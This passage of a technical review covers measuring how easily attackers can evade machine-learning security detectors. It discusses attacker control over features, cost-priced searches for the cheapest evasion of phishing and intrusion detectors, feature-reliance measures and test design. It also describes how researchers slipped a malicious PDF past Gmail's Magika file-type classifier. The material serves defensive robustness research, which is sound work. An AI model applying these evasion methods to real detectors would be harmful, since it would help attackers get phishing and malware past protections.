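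### Sets of feasible values

Even a well-calibrated score would leave out which values the attacker can reach. Research on software bugs has run into the same problem. In *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, Lacombe and Bardin (2025) wanted to help developers decide which reported bugs to fix first. In December 2024, the bug-finding system Syzbot listed 1,561 open bugs for the Linux kernel alone. A bug tends to be more dangerous when an attacker can control its details, such as how many bytes a faulty program writes past the end of a memory buffer.

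They compare several definitions of control over a variable, all based on what they call its domain of control. This is the set of values that the variable can take at a given point in the program, for some input the attacker could supply. If *D* is that set and *T* is the set of all values that the variable's type allows, the definitions are:

- Weak control: *D* contains at least two values.
- Strong control: *D* equals *T*.
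- Quantitative control: ln|*D*| / ln|*T*|, which compares the number of reachable values with the number of all values on a logarithmic scale.
- Weighted quantitative control: the sum of the weights of the values in *D*, divided by the sum of the weights of those in *T*, where more dangerous values have larger weights.

An example program shows why the first three are not enough. It copies a message into a 256-byte buffer and has two bugs, each of which lets the attacker choose among 40 copy sizes. In one bug, the sizes run from 2⁶⁴ − 40 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, which are so large that the program always crashes. In the other, they run from 257 to 296, so the attacker can write up to 40 bytes of chosen data just past the buffer and may be able to take over the program. Both bugs give weak control but not strong control, and both have a quantitative score of about 0.083. When Lacombe and Bardin give more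 weight to small overflows, the crashing bug's score falls to almost 0, while the other bug's score is 0.084.

A count can be large even when the attacker has no useful control. In one real bug, an attacker could overwrite an address that the program would jump to, and the count-based score was 0.97 out of 1. A valid address needed zeros in its top two bytes, but the overwriting data came from a text string, which couldn't contain zero bytes. Giving invalid addresses no weight reduced the score to 0.

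Lacombe and Bardin compared the scores with their own manual ratings of 15 cases, including the two bugs in the example program. Weighted control matched all 15 ratings and the plain count matched 7. CVSS, the standard severity score for vulnerabilities, was available for 12 cases and matched 6. They also chose the weights, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks. The plain count's failure is more convincing because anyone can verify from the code that two equally large sets have very different consequences.

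To find the sets, the Shrink and Split method follows one known path through the program and records the conditions each value must satisfy. A solver finds the lowest and highest values that meet these conditions, then looks for an impossible value between them. If it finds one, the method splits the interval there and repeats this on both parts until no interval contains a gap or it reaches a limit on splits.

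PS₂ also counts values, but it includes every value the feature can take, whether or not this attacker can reach it. Suppose that an exploit needs at least 2,000 bytes from the client and that the attacker can pad the flow to 60,000. With no correlated features, bytes sent would have a PS of 1. One detector classifies flows below 1,500 bytes as harmless, which is too small for the exploit. Another, trained on a network with many large uploads, classifies flows above 10,000 bytes as harmless, which the attacker can reach by padding. The PS is the same for both detectors, but comparing the attacker's range of 2,000 to 60,000 bytes with the flows each detector classifies as harmless shows that only the second is exposed through this feature.

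The interval takes more work to obtain. Lacombe and Bardin's tool can read the conditions from a program, but many of the conditions on a network flow depend on a remote server and the network in between. A defender would have to find those by sending real traffic for each kind of attack. Lacombe and Bardin acknowledge that an expert has to choose the weights and that analyzing a single path can miss values that another path can reach.

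PS takes much less effort to compute than the intervals, and it doesn't depend on a particular model, so a team can use it before any model exists. A team with 88 features could compute the scores first and then measure intervals only for the 50 that score above zero. For the other 38, a simpler check would do: whether the reason for each zero applies to the attacker the team has in mind.

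## Price the changes and find the cheapest evasion

A Perturb-ability Score rates one feature at a time, but an evasion often needs several changes at once, and some are much harder or more expensive for the attacker than others. If the defender assigns a cost to every change the attacker could make, a program can search for the lowest-cost combination that gets a particular case past the threshold. The total cost of that combination is the case's evasion cost.

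Most research on evasion limits the size of the changes rather than their price, an approach carried over from image recognition. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that limiting size makes little sense for a table of features. For example, switching a payment from an Android phone to an iPhone has no clear size, but it has a price because the thief has to get an iPhone. Their cost function *c*(*x*, *x′*) gives the price of turning the row *x* into the row *x′*, which is zero only if nothing changes. Increasing a feature can cost more than decreasing it, and the prices of separate changes can add up.

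### A worked example

Suppose a detector's score for one attack has to fall by 3 before the attack gets through. The attacker can make three changes, whose effects add up:

| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

B alone is enough and costs 4. A and C together also lower the score by 3 but cost only 2, so the evasion cost is 2.

The defender could freeze A by computing that feature from data the attacker can't reach. The attacker then has to use B, and the cost rises to 4. If the defender freezes B as well, the attacker has only C, which lowers the score by 1, and the attack fails at any budget.

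Freezing A raises the cost of evasion, while freezing both A and B blocks it. The higher cost stops only attackers who can't or won't pay it, and defenders rarely know an attacker's budget. Freezing both works whatever the budget, provided that attackers really can't change those features.

Raising the cost of a change also helps only up to a point. If A's cost rises from 1 to 3, A and C together cost 4, the same as B. Raising it further achieves nothing, because the attacker switches to B. Freezing C alone would also raise the cost of evasion to 4, even though C has the smallest effect on the score, because A isn't enough without it. A defender who rated the three changes separately would miss both the limit on raising A's cost and the benefit of freezing C.

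Three changes can be combined in only seven ways, but thirty can be combined in over a billion. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) treats the problem as finding the shortest route on a map, where each version of the row is a place, each permitted change is a road, and the price of the change is the road's length. Uniform-cost search can find this route by always continuing from the cheapest version it has reached so far. In the example, it tries A and C at a cost of 1 each, and neither evades the classifier. It then tries both together at a cost of 2, which works, and stops. It has already tried everything cheaper, so no cheaper evasion can exist among the listed changes. The program runs the classifier on every version it tries, so the effect of a combination doesn't have to equal the sum of the effects of its changes, and the defender doesn't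 need a ranking of the features the model relies on.

To predict how well the whole detector resists evasion, the defender repeats the search on a sample of the attacks the detector catches. The predicted attack success rate is the share of these attacks whose evasion cost is within the attacker's budget. Suppose the sample has ten attacks, of which nine have evasion costs of 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 9, and the other has no evasion. A budget of 2 gives a success rate of 40%, a budget of 4 gives 70%, and no budget gives more than 90%.

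The budget can also vary from case to case. Kireev and colleagues define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches a margin τ. If disguising an attack doesn't change its gain *g*(*x*), the attacker will spend up to *g*(*x*) − τ on the disguise. A thief who wants at least $20 of profit would spend up to $180 to disguise a $200 payment and up to $1,980 to disguise a $2,000 one. An evasion cost of $300 would therefore deter the first payment but not the second. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, defences that treated every case as equally valuable could weaken a model against attackers who cared about the gain.

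### Earlier searches without prices

Several earlier methods searched for evasions under realistic constraints but didn't price the changes. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) attacks neural networks by changing the feature with the strongest effect on the score, then recalculating the totals, averages and ratios that depend on it. One evasion of a botnet detector added 12 connections, each carrying about 112 kilobytes over seven minutes. The method limited the distance between the original row and the changed one to 14, but that distance doesn't obviously translate into what the extra connections would cost a botnet's operator.

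Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the constraints from data instead of writing them by hand. They started with a long list of possible rules and deleted each one that a real example broke. On intrusion and phishing data, up to 82% of the rows altered by standard attacks broke a remaining rule. Enforcing the rules raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%, although that figure counts any row the method couldn't repair as correctly classified.

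In *AdvCat*, Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest set of changes to categorical features, whose values are names rather than quantities. By altering at most five log entries, they caused what they call a complete loss of accuracy in DeepLog, an intrusion detector that predicts the next entry in a system log. Counting changes gives them all the same price. In the worked example, this method would select B, a single change, over the combination of A and C, which costs half as much.

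### Pricing changes to phishing websites

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applies the full method to detectors of phishing websites. The dataset is public and contains 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing. Each site has 30 features, each with the value −1 if it looks like phishing, 0 if it is neutral and 1 if it looks legitimate.

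They trained four detectors on three quarters of the sites: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and three ensembles of decision trees. On the remaining sites, the detectors had an AUC of 0.979 to 0.995. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random phishing site a higher suspicion score than a random legitimate one, so 1 is perfect.

The simulated attacker can only move features towards legitimate values, at these prices:

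| Features | Examples | −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Link targets, security certificate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Semi-domain | Registration length, Google indexing | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS record, traffic | 4 | 8 | 4 |

In the base schedule, one unit stands for a change that the site's operator can make within a day, and four units for one that takes several weeks. A strict schedule uses the same units, but attackers cannot raise an infrastructure feature to 1. Allagan and colleagues based the time scale on earlier measurements of phishing campaigns, half of which lasted less than 21 hours.

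They then ran a uniform-cost search on 300 phishing sites that all four detectors had caught, up to a total cost of 18. They define these measures:

- The minimal evasion cost (MEC) of a site is the lowest total price of any set of permitted changes that makes the detector call it legitimate.
- The no-evasion share is the proportion of sites for which the search finds no evasion within 18 units. The median MEC leaves these sites out.
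- The survival rate *S*(*B*) is the share of sites whose MEC is above the budget *B*.
- The feature robustness index (FRI) is the average of *S*(*B*) over budgets from 0 to 18. A site with no evasion counts as surviving at every budget.
- The robustness concentration index (RCI₃) takes all the edits in the cheapest evasions and gives the share that fall on the three most often edited features.

A site with no evasion can raise the FRI without changing the median. If three sites have MECs of 1, 2 and 2 and a fourth has no evasion, the median is 2. *S*(*B*) is 1 below a budget of 1, 0.75 from 1 to 2, and 0.25 from 2 to 18, so the FRI is (1 + 0.75 + 16 × 0.25)/18, or 0.32. Without the fourth site, the median would still be 2, but the FRI would be 0.09.

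The results cover the full feature set and two smaller ones. RA-8 has eight features, mostly about infrastructure, and VA-7b has seven about the site's presentation.

| Features and schedule | Accuracy | Median MEC | FRI | RCI₃ | No evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, base | 93–97% | 2 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.82–0.96 | 0% |
| Full, strict | 93–97% | 2 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.78–0.98 | 0% |
| RA-8, base | 87–90% | 2 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.97–1.00 | 0% |
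| RA-8, strict, logistic regression | 87% | 2 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0% |
| RA-8, strict, tree ensembles | 90% | 2 | 0.23–0.25 | 1.00 | 17–19% |
| VA-7b, base | 86–87% | 1 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.88–1.00 | 0% |

With the full feature set, half of the phishing sites could get past a nearly perfect detector with changes totaling two units or less, the amount assigned to making one surface feature look legitimate. Against the three detectors with published survival rates, 72% to 78% of sites could escape detection within two units, and at least 97% could within four. At least 78% of the edits were to three features. For the gradient-boosted trees, these were the link targets, the certificate and the address where the site's form sends data.

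The search can query the detector an unlimited number of times, which a real phisher can't do. In a simpler search limited to 50 queries, survival at a budget of 2 was at most 0.08 higher with the full feature set.

The absolute FRI values don't match the stated formula. If the median MEC is 2 and no change costs less than 1, the formula gives an FRI of at least 1.5/18, or 0.083, but two of the detectors have a published value of 0.076 on the full set. The differences between rows are probably still informative.

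### Similar costs across the four detectors

Allagan and colleagues conclude that feature prices matter more than the type of model, and they support this with a proposition about a cost floor. Let α be the share of detected phishing sites that can evade detection through a single change at the lowest available price. Then at least a share α of the detected sites have an MEC no higher than that price. If α is at least one half, the median MEC is no higher than that price either.

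The proposition is true almost by definition, and it doesn't rule out that a different model would help. A detector that relied less on features that are easy for attackers to change could have a smaller α, and Allagan and colleagues accept that α depends on where the classifier draws its boundary. On the full feature set, α was only about 0.31 under the base schedule, so the proposition doesn't explain the median of 2.

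The stronger evidence is that all four detectors had the same median cost. But the costs are small whole numbers, so equal medians can hide differences. The middle half of the costs ran from 1 to 2 for logistic regression and from 2 to 3 for the random forest. The comparison also included no neural network. Model type can matter, since Zaro's tree ensembles withstood the same permitted changes that defeated the convolutional network.

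### Blocked paths in the restricted feature set

RA-8 was meant to make evasion harder by relying on infrastructure. Under the base schedule it had almost no effect, because it kept the certificate, which a phisher can obtain free within a day. At least 97% of the cheapest evasions started with the certificate, and the median MEC stayed at 2.

Under the strict schedule, 17% to 19% of sites could not evade the tree ensembles, and the FRI more than doubled. The median evasion cost among the remaining sites was still 2. Including the blocked sites would not change the median, since at least three quarters of the others could evade at a cost of 2 or less. The strict schedule therefore blocked evasion for a minority of sites and left its cost about the same for the rest.

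The blocked sites already had legitimate-looking certificates, so their operators had no cheap improvement left to make, and the strict schedule ruled out full improvements to infrastructure. An operator with a suspicious certificate could replace it. Logistic regression had no blocked sites, so other permitted changes must have been enough to cross its threshold.

Allagan and colleagues also raised prices while leaving every evasion path open. Moving the certificate to the semi-domain price group raised the median for RA-8 from 2 to 3 but had no effect on the full set, where attackers could use other surface features. Doubling all surface prices doubled the full set's median to 4. Doubling infrastructure prices left it at 2 because the cheapest evasions rarely used infrastructure features.

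The 17% to 19% figure depends heavily on the assumption that attackers can't make their infrastructure look legitimate. An attacker who breaks into an established website immediately gets its age, DNS record and traffic. Attackers can also register a domain months before a campaign, even if the campaign itself is short. Allagan and colleagues expect the blocked share to shrink or vanish if attackers can also add harmless-looking content to a page. The search also stopped at 18 units, so some of these sites might have had an evasion above that limit.

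Adding up prices feature by feature would also overstate the cost of a break-in, which changes several features for a single payment. The defender should price the real edit and then recompute the row, as with padding or delay in network traffic. Allagan and colleagues edited only feature rows, and they say the 2015 dataset is too old for its numbers to apply to current phishing without new tests.

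### Where the prices come from

The phishing prices are expert judgement. Allagan and colleagues say the prices measure effort rather than money, and that their order matters more than their exact values. When they varied each price at random by up to 20%, the median stayed at 2. This suggests that small errors have little effect, but the test didn't cover large ones, such as calling a change impossible when attackers can buy it.

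Market prices are easier to check. A defender can look up the price of a domain name, a rented server or, for fraud, an established account, and compare it directly with the attacker's gain. Costs still vary between attackers, since someone who already controls thousands of infected machines pays almost nothing to send more traffic.

Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. A detector that resists an attacker who pays the lowest plausible prices also resists one who pays more. The strict phishing schedule is not a lower bound, because it assigns an infinite price to changes that some attackers can make.

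Past attacks alone may not be enough for a defender to infer prices. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by what they believe about the model, which changes they can make, and what they want to achieve. It proves that, for linear models, an observed attack can't identify the attacker without further knowledge. Even if the defender knows two of these three things, any given attack is the best choice under some version of the third.

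In the worked example, suppose the defender sees an attacker use B alone, which the defender thinks costs twice as much as necessary. B may be cheaper for this attacker than the defender assumed, or the attacker may not know that A and C work.

Choi and colleagues tested the inference on simulated attacks. On two real datasets with linear models, they reproduced the attacks perfectly, but their estimates of what the attacker could do were further from the truth than their starting guess. Attacks on models with squared terms give more information about the attacker, because the best attack varies from case to case. With these models, the estimates of the attacker's abilities and goals were almost perfect on artificial data. On a real dataset of handwritten digits, the score for abilities was only 0.19 to 0.49, where 1 is as good as knowing the truth and 0 is no better than the starting guess.

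Imperfect estimates of the attacker can still help. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, training a model against the attacker's inferred beliefs and goals gave roughly 90% to 100% of the improvement that came from knowing the true ones. Prices, however, are part of the attacker's abilities, and training against the true abilities improved the defence too little to show how well inferred ones would work. The defender in these experiments also had the original version of every altered input, which a real defender seldom has.

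Defenders can at least use observed attacks to correct prices that are too high. If a working attack includes a change that the defender had given an infinite price, the defender should assign it a finite one and rerun the search.

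## Weigh attacker control by the model's reliance on each feature

Controllability labels and Perturb-ability Scores are the same for every model, so they don't reflect how much a particular classifier relies on each feature. Searching for the evasion that takes the least effort does reflect this, but it requires attacking each model. A defender who wants to compare several models without attacking them needs a separate measure of reliance.

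Li's transfer attacks used the same altered rows against every model, so they show how much the model matters when the attacker's control is fixed. On RT-IoT2022, the attacks succeeded 7.2 times as often against language models as against LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, but on HIKARI-2021 they succeeded 1.43 times as often against LightGBM as against language models. Results can also vary between training runs of the same design. Zaro trained the convolutional network five times on different samples of the data, and its detection rate after large changes ranged from 7.1% to 31.5%.

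### Measuring reliance

To find a feature's permutation importance, the assessor shuffles only that feature's values among the test cases and measures the model's accuracy again. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the importance is 15 percentage points. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the model ignores the feature or another feature supplies the same information.

A gradient is the slope of the model's output or error as one feature changes slightly. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, average its absolute size over the test cases:

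*Sᵢ* = average of |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*|

*L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is, and *xᵢ* is the feature. Gradients suit neural networks but not decision trees, because a tree's score changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's split values. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even for a feature that decides the outcome.

SHAP values divide a single prediction among the features. The method starts from a baseline, such as the average score, then reveals the case's feature values one at a time and credits each with the change in score. Because a feature's credit can depend on the order, the method averages it over all possible orders. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and an attack flow scores 0.8. Timing might get a credit of 0.4, packet size 0.3 and reply volume −0.1, which add up to the difference of 0.6. A negative credit means the value made the flow look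 less like an attack.

An assessor can describe the whole model by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases and converting the averages to shares of their total. For the flow above, the shares would be 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) averages over 200 test cases and checks a decision tree's SHAP ranking against the tree's built-in importance scores.

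A feature can matter for accuracy without being much use to an attacker. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021), which tests malware detectors, distinguishes a feature's contribution to accuracy from its power to flip a decision. It recommends that antivirus developers use a measure that includes the power to flip decisions.

### A simple combined estimate

The simplest way to combine control and reliance is to multiply them for each feature and add up the results:

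exposure = Σ *cᵢrᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the feature's controllability, from 0 to 1, and *rᵢ* is its share of the model's reliance. The sum is an illustration, not an established measure. Perturb-ability Scores would need rescaling to serve as *cᵢ*, because none lies between 0 and 0.574.

| Feature | Controllability | Reliance, model A | Reliance, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's packet size | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
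| Connection rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Server's reply volume | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Exposure** | | **0.75** | **0.30** |

Model A looks more exposed because most of its reliance is on a feature that the attacker fully controls.

*A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) scores power-grid features for a similar purpose. It divides a feature's SHAP value in the model that sets generator output by its SHAP value in a separate attack detector. A high ratio indicates that changing the feature would affect the grid a lot and be hard to detect. But a ratio can be large simply because its denominator is tiny. A feature with an influence of 0.02 and a detectability of 0.001 scores 20, while one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores only 5. The score also doesn't account for whether an attacker can change the feature.

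An older measure, weight evenness, depends only on the model. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) explains that a linear classifier with evenly spread weights should force an attacker to change more features. This measure would penalize model B for relying heavily on the server's replies, even though the attacker can't change them.

### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose each model's score is a weighted sum of the features, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and its weight is its share in the table. An attack with all three features at 1 scores 1 in either model. The attacker can lower packet size to 0 and connection rate to 0.5, which reduces the score by 0.75 in model A and 0.30 in model B. In this special case, exposure is the largest drop in score the attacker can cause.

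The threshold determines whether that drop is enough to evade detection. If model A raises an alarm above 0.2, it still catches the altered attack, which scores 0.25. If model B raises an alarm above 0.75, it misses the altered attack, which scores 0.70. Model B fails despite its lower exposure because its malicious cases lie closer to the threshold.

The ranking can also reverse when features substitute for one another. Suppose one detector raises an alarm if either the client's packet rate or the server's reply volume is high, and a second does so only if both of these and the server's packet count are high. For a flow where all three features are high, compared with a baseline where all three are low, SHAP gives each feature half the credit in the first detector and a third in the second. If the attacker controls only the client's packet rate, the exposures are 0.50 and 0.33. But lowering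 that rate always evades the second detector, and it has no effect on the first because the high reply volume still triggers the alarm.

Permutation importance would mislead in another way here. If both features are high in every attack, shuffling either one never makes the first detector miss an attack. Importance measured by missed attacks would therefore be zero for both features, although the detector uses only those two.

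Such overlap is common in network data. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) used the two best feature rankings to remove 85% and 90% of the input columns, then retrained the classifiers. F1 typically fell by less than one percentage point, so the remaining columns must have held nearly all the useful information. But because the classifiers were retrained, the result doesn't show how an existing model would respond if an attacker changed those columns.

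The direction in which an attacker can change a feature can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the attacker can only pad packets, and model A treats larger packets as more suspicious while model B treats them as less suspicious. Padding doesn't help against A, so its exposure falls from 0.75 to 0.15, while B's stays at 0.30. An attacker who can move a feature only in the harmless direction also gains nothing if its value already looks harmless.

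In an experiment in *Mate! Are You Really Aware?*, changing 75 features lowered one malware sample's score to 0.28, below the detector's threshold of 0.5, but another's stayed at 0.92. The paper's explanation is that evasion depends on how many changeable features have values that point towards malware. An assessor can allow for this by keeping the signs of the SHAP values and counting only the controllable features that push a detected attack towards an alarm.

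### Attacks on the most important features

Zilouchian, Chavez and Koch (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence that a model's reliance on particular features can show where it is weak. In *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, they ranked an intrusion detector's features by permutation importance, then moved the top 5, 10 or 20 towards harmless values in the malicious test cases. They lowered any value above the 95th percentile of harmless traffic to that percentile, and raised any value below the 5th percentile to the 5th.

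They measured the effect with PR-AUC, which summarizes the trade-off between the share of attacks caught (recall) and the share of alarms that are real (precision). A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing gets a score about equal to the share of attacks in the data.

| Features moved | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9983 |
| Top 5 | 0.6148 |
| Top 10 | 0.5790 |
| Top 20 | 0.6307 |

In the worst case, recall fell from about 99% to 34%, and the detector missed more than 41,000 attacks.

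Zilouchian and colleagues chose these features by their importance to the model, not by how much control an attacker has over them. The influential ones included the share of recent connections with setup errors and the share that went to the same service, which an attacker can control only indirectly. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if an attacker could change the features the model relies on most, but not whether any attacker can. They also report no comparison with features that the model hardly used, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from choosing important ones.

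The partial recovery with 20 features shows that this attack was not optimized. An attacker who controlled 20 features could leave ten of them alone, so an optimized attack would do at least as well with 20 as with 10.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, looked for features that were important to a model and sensitive to small changes. Their transfer attack concentrated on these features and succeeded 70% of the time on average, which they call a 30% improvement over four earlier methods. Some of the gain may have come from a better surrogate model. They also found that a model trained only on these sensitive features could still be highly accurate.

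How informative a feature is in the data is a less reliable guide to evasion risk than how much the model relies on it. In *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection* (2014), only two of the nine features that a standard selection method rated most informative were among those the attacks changed most often. The selection method scores how much each feature reveals on its own about whether a site is malicious, but a trained model may use the features quite differently.

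In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021), McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues assessed features by attacking a classifier they had trained to separate distributed denial-of-service traffic from harmless traffic in CICIDS2017. Its accuracy was 100% on unaltered flows but 58.57% under FGSM, an attack that changes all the features at once in the directions that increase the model's error. They then repeatedly removed the feature that the attack had changed most and retrained the model. Accuracy under attack rose to 78.63%, with no loss on unaltered traffic.

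The improvement is less certain than those averages suggest, because the results varied by ±15 percentage points before the removals and ±8 afterwards. The ranking also may not measure the model's reliance on each feature. FGSM moves every feature with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so differences in the size of the change may come more from limits on the permitted values than from reliance. McCarthy and colleagues let the attack alter every feature, but acknowledged that a real attacker has to leave some unchanged.

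### Gradients and tree ensembles

A gradient-based assessment of a tree model can be badly wrong. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) limited how far an attack could move each feature, and averaged the model's accuracy over ten limits from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. For XGBoost on phishing data, the average was 0.98 under an attack that estimates gradients but 0.36 under a random search. The gradient attack had found almost no slope to follow, and more queries didn't help. A defender who used gradients to measure how much the same model relies on each feature would have the same problem.

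These attacks could change every feature, which may help explain why the trees did so much worse than in Zaro's experiments, where some features were off limits. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's accuracy under random search was close to zero once features could move by more than 0.167 standard deviations. The contrast fits Zaro's suggestion that trees resist attacks because of features the attacker can't change, but it doesn't confirm it, because the datasets and scales differ. Zaro measured changes on a logarithmic scale. Without logarithms, a few enormous flows can inflate the standard deviation of byte counts so much that 0.3 standard deviations is a huge change for an ordinary flow.

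### SHAP drift and unstable attributions

An attack can change a model's explanations as well as its decisions. SHAP drift measures how far a feature's SHAP value φ*ᵢ* moves when the attack turns the row *x* into *x′*:

Δφ*ᵢ* = average of |φ*ᵢ*(*x′*) − φ*ᵢ*(*x*)|

In their first 2026 study, Rajhans and Khawarey computed drift and gradients for a small neural network that detects phishing. Gradients were largest for insecure forms, dashes in the address and mismatched domain names, while drift was largest for features describing redirects and links to outside resources. They conclude that mostly the same features rank highest on both measures, although the examples they name for each are different.

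The rankings by drift and by gradient would automatically agree to some extent. In a weighted-sum model, a feature's SHAP value changes by its weight times the change in the feature. If the attack changes every feature by the same amount, ranking features by drift gives the same order as ranking them by weight or by gradient. High drift therefore adds little independent evidence that a feature is a weak point.

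Drift can be large even when the decisions barely change. The gradient-estimating attack that barely affected XGBoost's predictions still moved its SHAP values. Rajhans and Khawarey compute an index by dividing the drift at each limit by the drift at the largest limit, averaging the results, and subtracting the average from 1. Steadily growing drift gives an index of 0.5, and drift that jumps to its full size immediately gives one near 0. XGBoost scored between 0.056 and 0.159 on four datasets, and random forest between 0.140 and 0.287. Because the index measures how early the drift occurs rather than its size, XGBoost had the better index under random search on HIKARI-2021 even though its drift was about ten times as large in absolute terms. That difference in size is partly due to SHAP using different units for the two models.

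Feature rankings can also disagree before any attack. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 12 combinations of model and attribution method on each of four intrusion datasets. The average overlap between their top-five lists was 0.17 to 0.32 (two lists that share two features have an overlap of 0.25). Different models may rely on different features, but that can't explain all of the disagreement, because the rankings from two common methods, SHAP and LIME, had a slightly negative correlation (−0.137) for a single neural network on NSL-KDD.

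One cause is that attribution methods query the model with invented rows, many of which no real flow could produce. Two models can agree on every possible flow and still get different explanations because they respond differently to impossible ones. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to invented rows around the case it explains. In six tests, repeated runs of LIME always selected the same top features. After El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed how it sampled rows and repaired those that broke protocol rules, the average overlap between runs dropped to 0.575.

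Attacks make the original ranking even harder to recover. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) found large shifts in rank for features such as packet gaps and total size. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether explanations could reveal which features an attack had changed, and the top-ranked feature was usually wrong. It was correct 6.4% of the time with LIME and 15.2% of the time with the version that respected protocol rules.

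For a forecast, the defender should measure the model's reliance on each feature with more than one method, using unaltered attacks that the model detects. If the methods give different shares of reliance, the defender can calculate exposure with each set and check whether the models' ranking changes. The shares also need recalculating after a large change, because a model that has stopped responding to timing may now depend mostly on packet size.

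## Design a test that the prediction could fail

Before using exposure figures or evasion costs to choose between models, a defender should check these predictions against the results of attacks. The check is useful only if the attack could show that the prediction is wrong. Many published attacks can't, because they rely on the same assumptions as the prediction.

### Grades of evidence

Researchers use "attack success" for outcomes ranging from an edited row in a dataset to a real crime. The table lists five kinds of test, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

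| Test | What happens | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted features | The tester edits controllable features in a table | Whether any real object could have that row |
| Valid rows | The tester also respects data types and recalculates dependent features | Whether real traffic or payments could produce the row and still do harm |
| Real objects | The tester changes the traffic, transaction or file, checks that the attack still works, and extracts the features again | Whether another part of the deployed system would stop it |
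| Live system | The tester sends the changed object through the deployed system | Whether real attackers would do the same |
| Real adversaries | Investigators study what attackers did | How often attackers failed, or succeeded unnoticed |

Li's attacks belong in the first row. They could give a flow a fractional number of packets, so Li rounded 17 whole-number features in NSL-KDD to measure the effect. Rounding had no measurable effect at a budget of 0.01, but it reduced the attack success rate by 3.6% at 0.05 and by 22% to 26% at 0.15 or more. Zaro's results barely changed when the attack recalculated dependent features, so no standard correction can convert a weaker kind of result into a stronger one.

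In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) ran three of these kinds of test on Magika, a Google neural network that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the wrong scanner may examine it. When the researchers didn't require the file to still open, changing five bytes misled Magika 90% of the time. When they changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments, reaching the same success rate across seven common formats took 13 bytes.

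Finally, they emailed a malicious PDF through Gmail to another account of their own, and it arrived. To get it through, they also had to pick a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, disguise it from older file-type tools, and remove its .pdf extension, because Gmail seemed to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. One delivered file proves that the attack is possible but doesn't establish a success rate against Gmail. The 90% applies only to Magika.

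Stronger evidence usually covers fewer cases. A tester can try thousands of edited table rows against dozens of models, but may have time to attack only a few of those models with real traffic. A reasonable compromise is to use valid rows to rank all the models, then use real objects to check part of the ranking.

### When the feature list also limits the attack

Zaro's attack could change 42 features but not the other 40, which include server-side statistics, protocol and flag counts. A detector that used only those 40 would resist this attack perfectly, whatever the budget or search method, even if a real attacker could easily change half of them. The experiment measures how models respond to changes in the 42 features, but it can't show that the other 40 are safe.

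The same problem affects exposure estimates. Suppose a defender gives the server's reply volume a controllability of 0 and predicts that a model relying on it will be hard to evade. An attack that keeps reply volume fixed will tend to confirm this. But if a client can inflate the replies by requesting large files, the prediction and the test share the same false assumption, so the test can't reveal the error.

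Li also reports that 0% of more than 500,000 altered rows contained a change to a feature outside the direct list. Li describes this rate as zero "by construction" and correctly treats it as a check on the code.

Changing the labels after seeing the attack results would also make a test circular. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* guards against this by basing its labels on network protocols, "not model performance". However, an attack that uses the same labels still can't be used to identify which ones are wrong.

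An attack limited by the list can still test the other half of the prediction, which is how much the model relies on each changeable feature. Li compared attacks guided by a surrogate with random changes to the same features, using one language model and a budget of 0.15. The guided attack succeeded 60.7% of the time on RT-IoT2022 and 12.6% on HIKARI-2021, compared with 45.2% and 8.9% for random changes. Knowing which features matter helped, but random changes still achieved about three quarters of the guided success rate on RT-IoT2022. When Li presented the flows in a different text format, random changes did as well as the guided attack or better.

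### Fixing the prediction before the attack

A fairer test separates the people who make the prediction from those who choose the attack:

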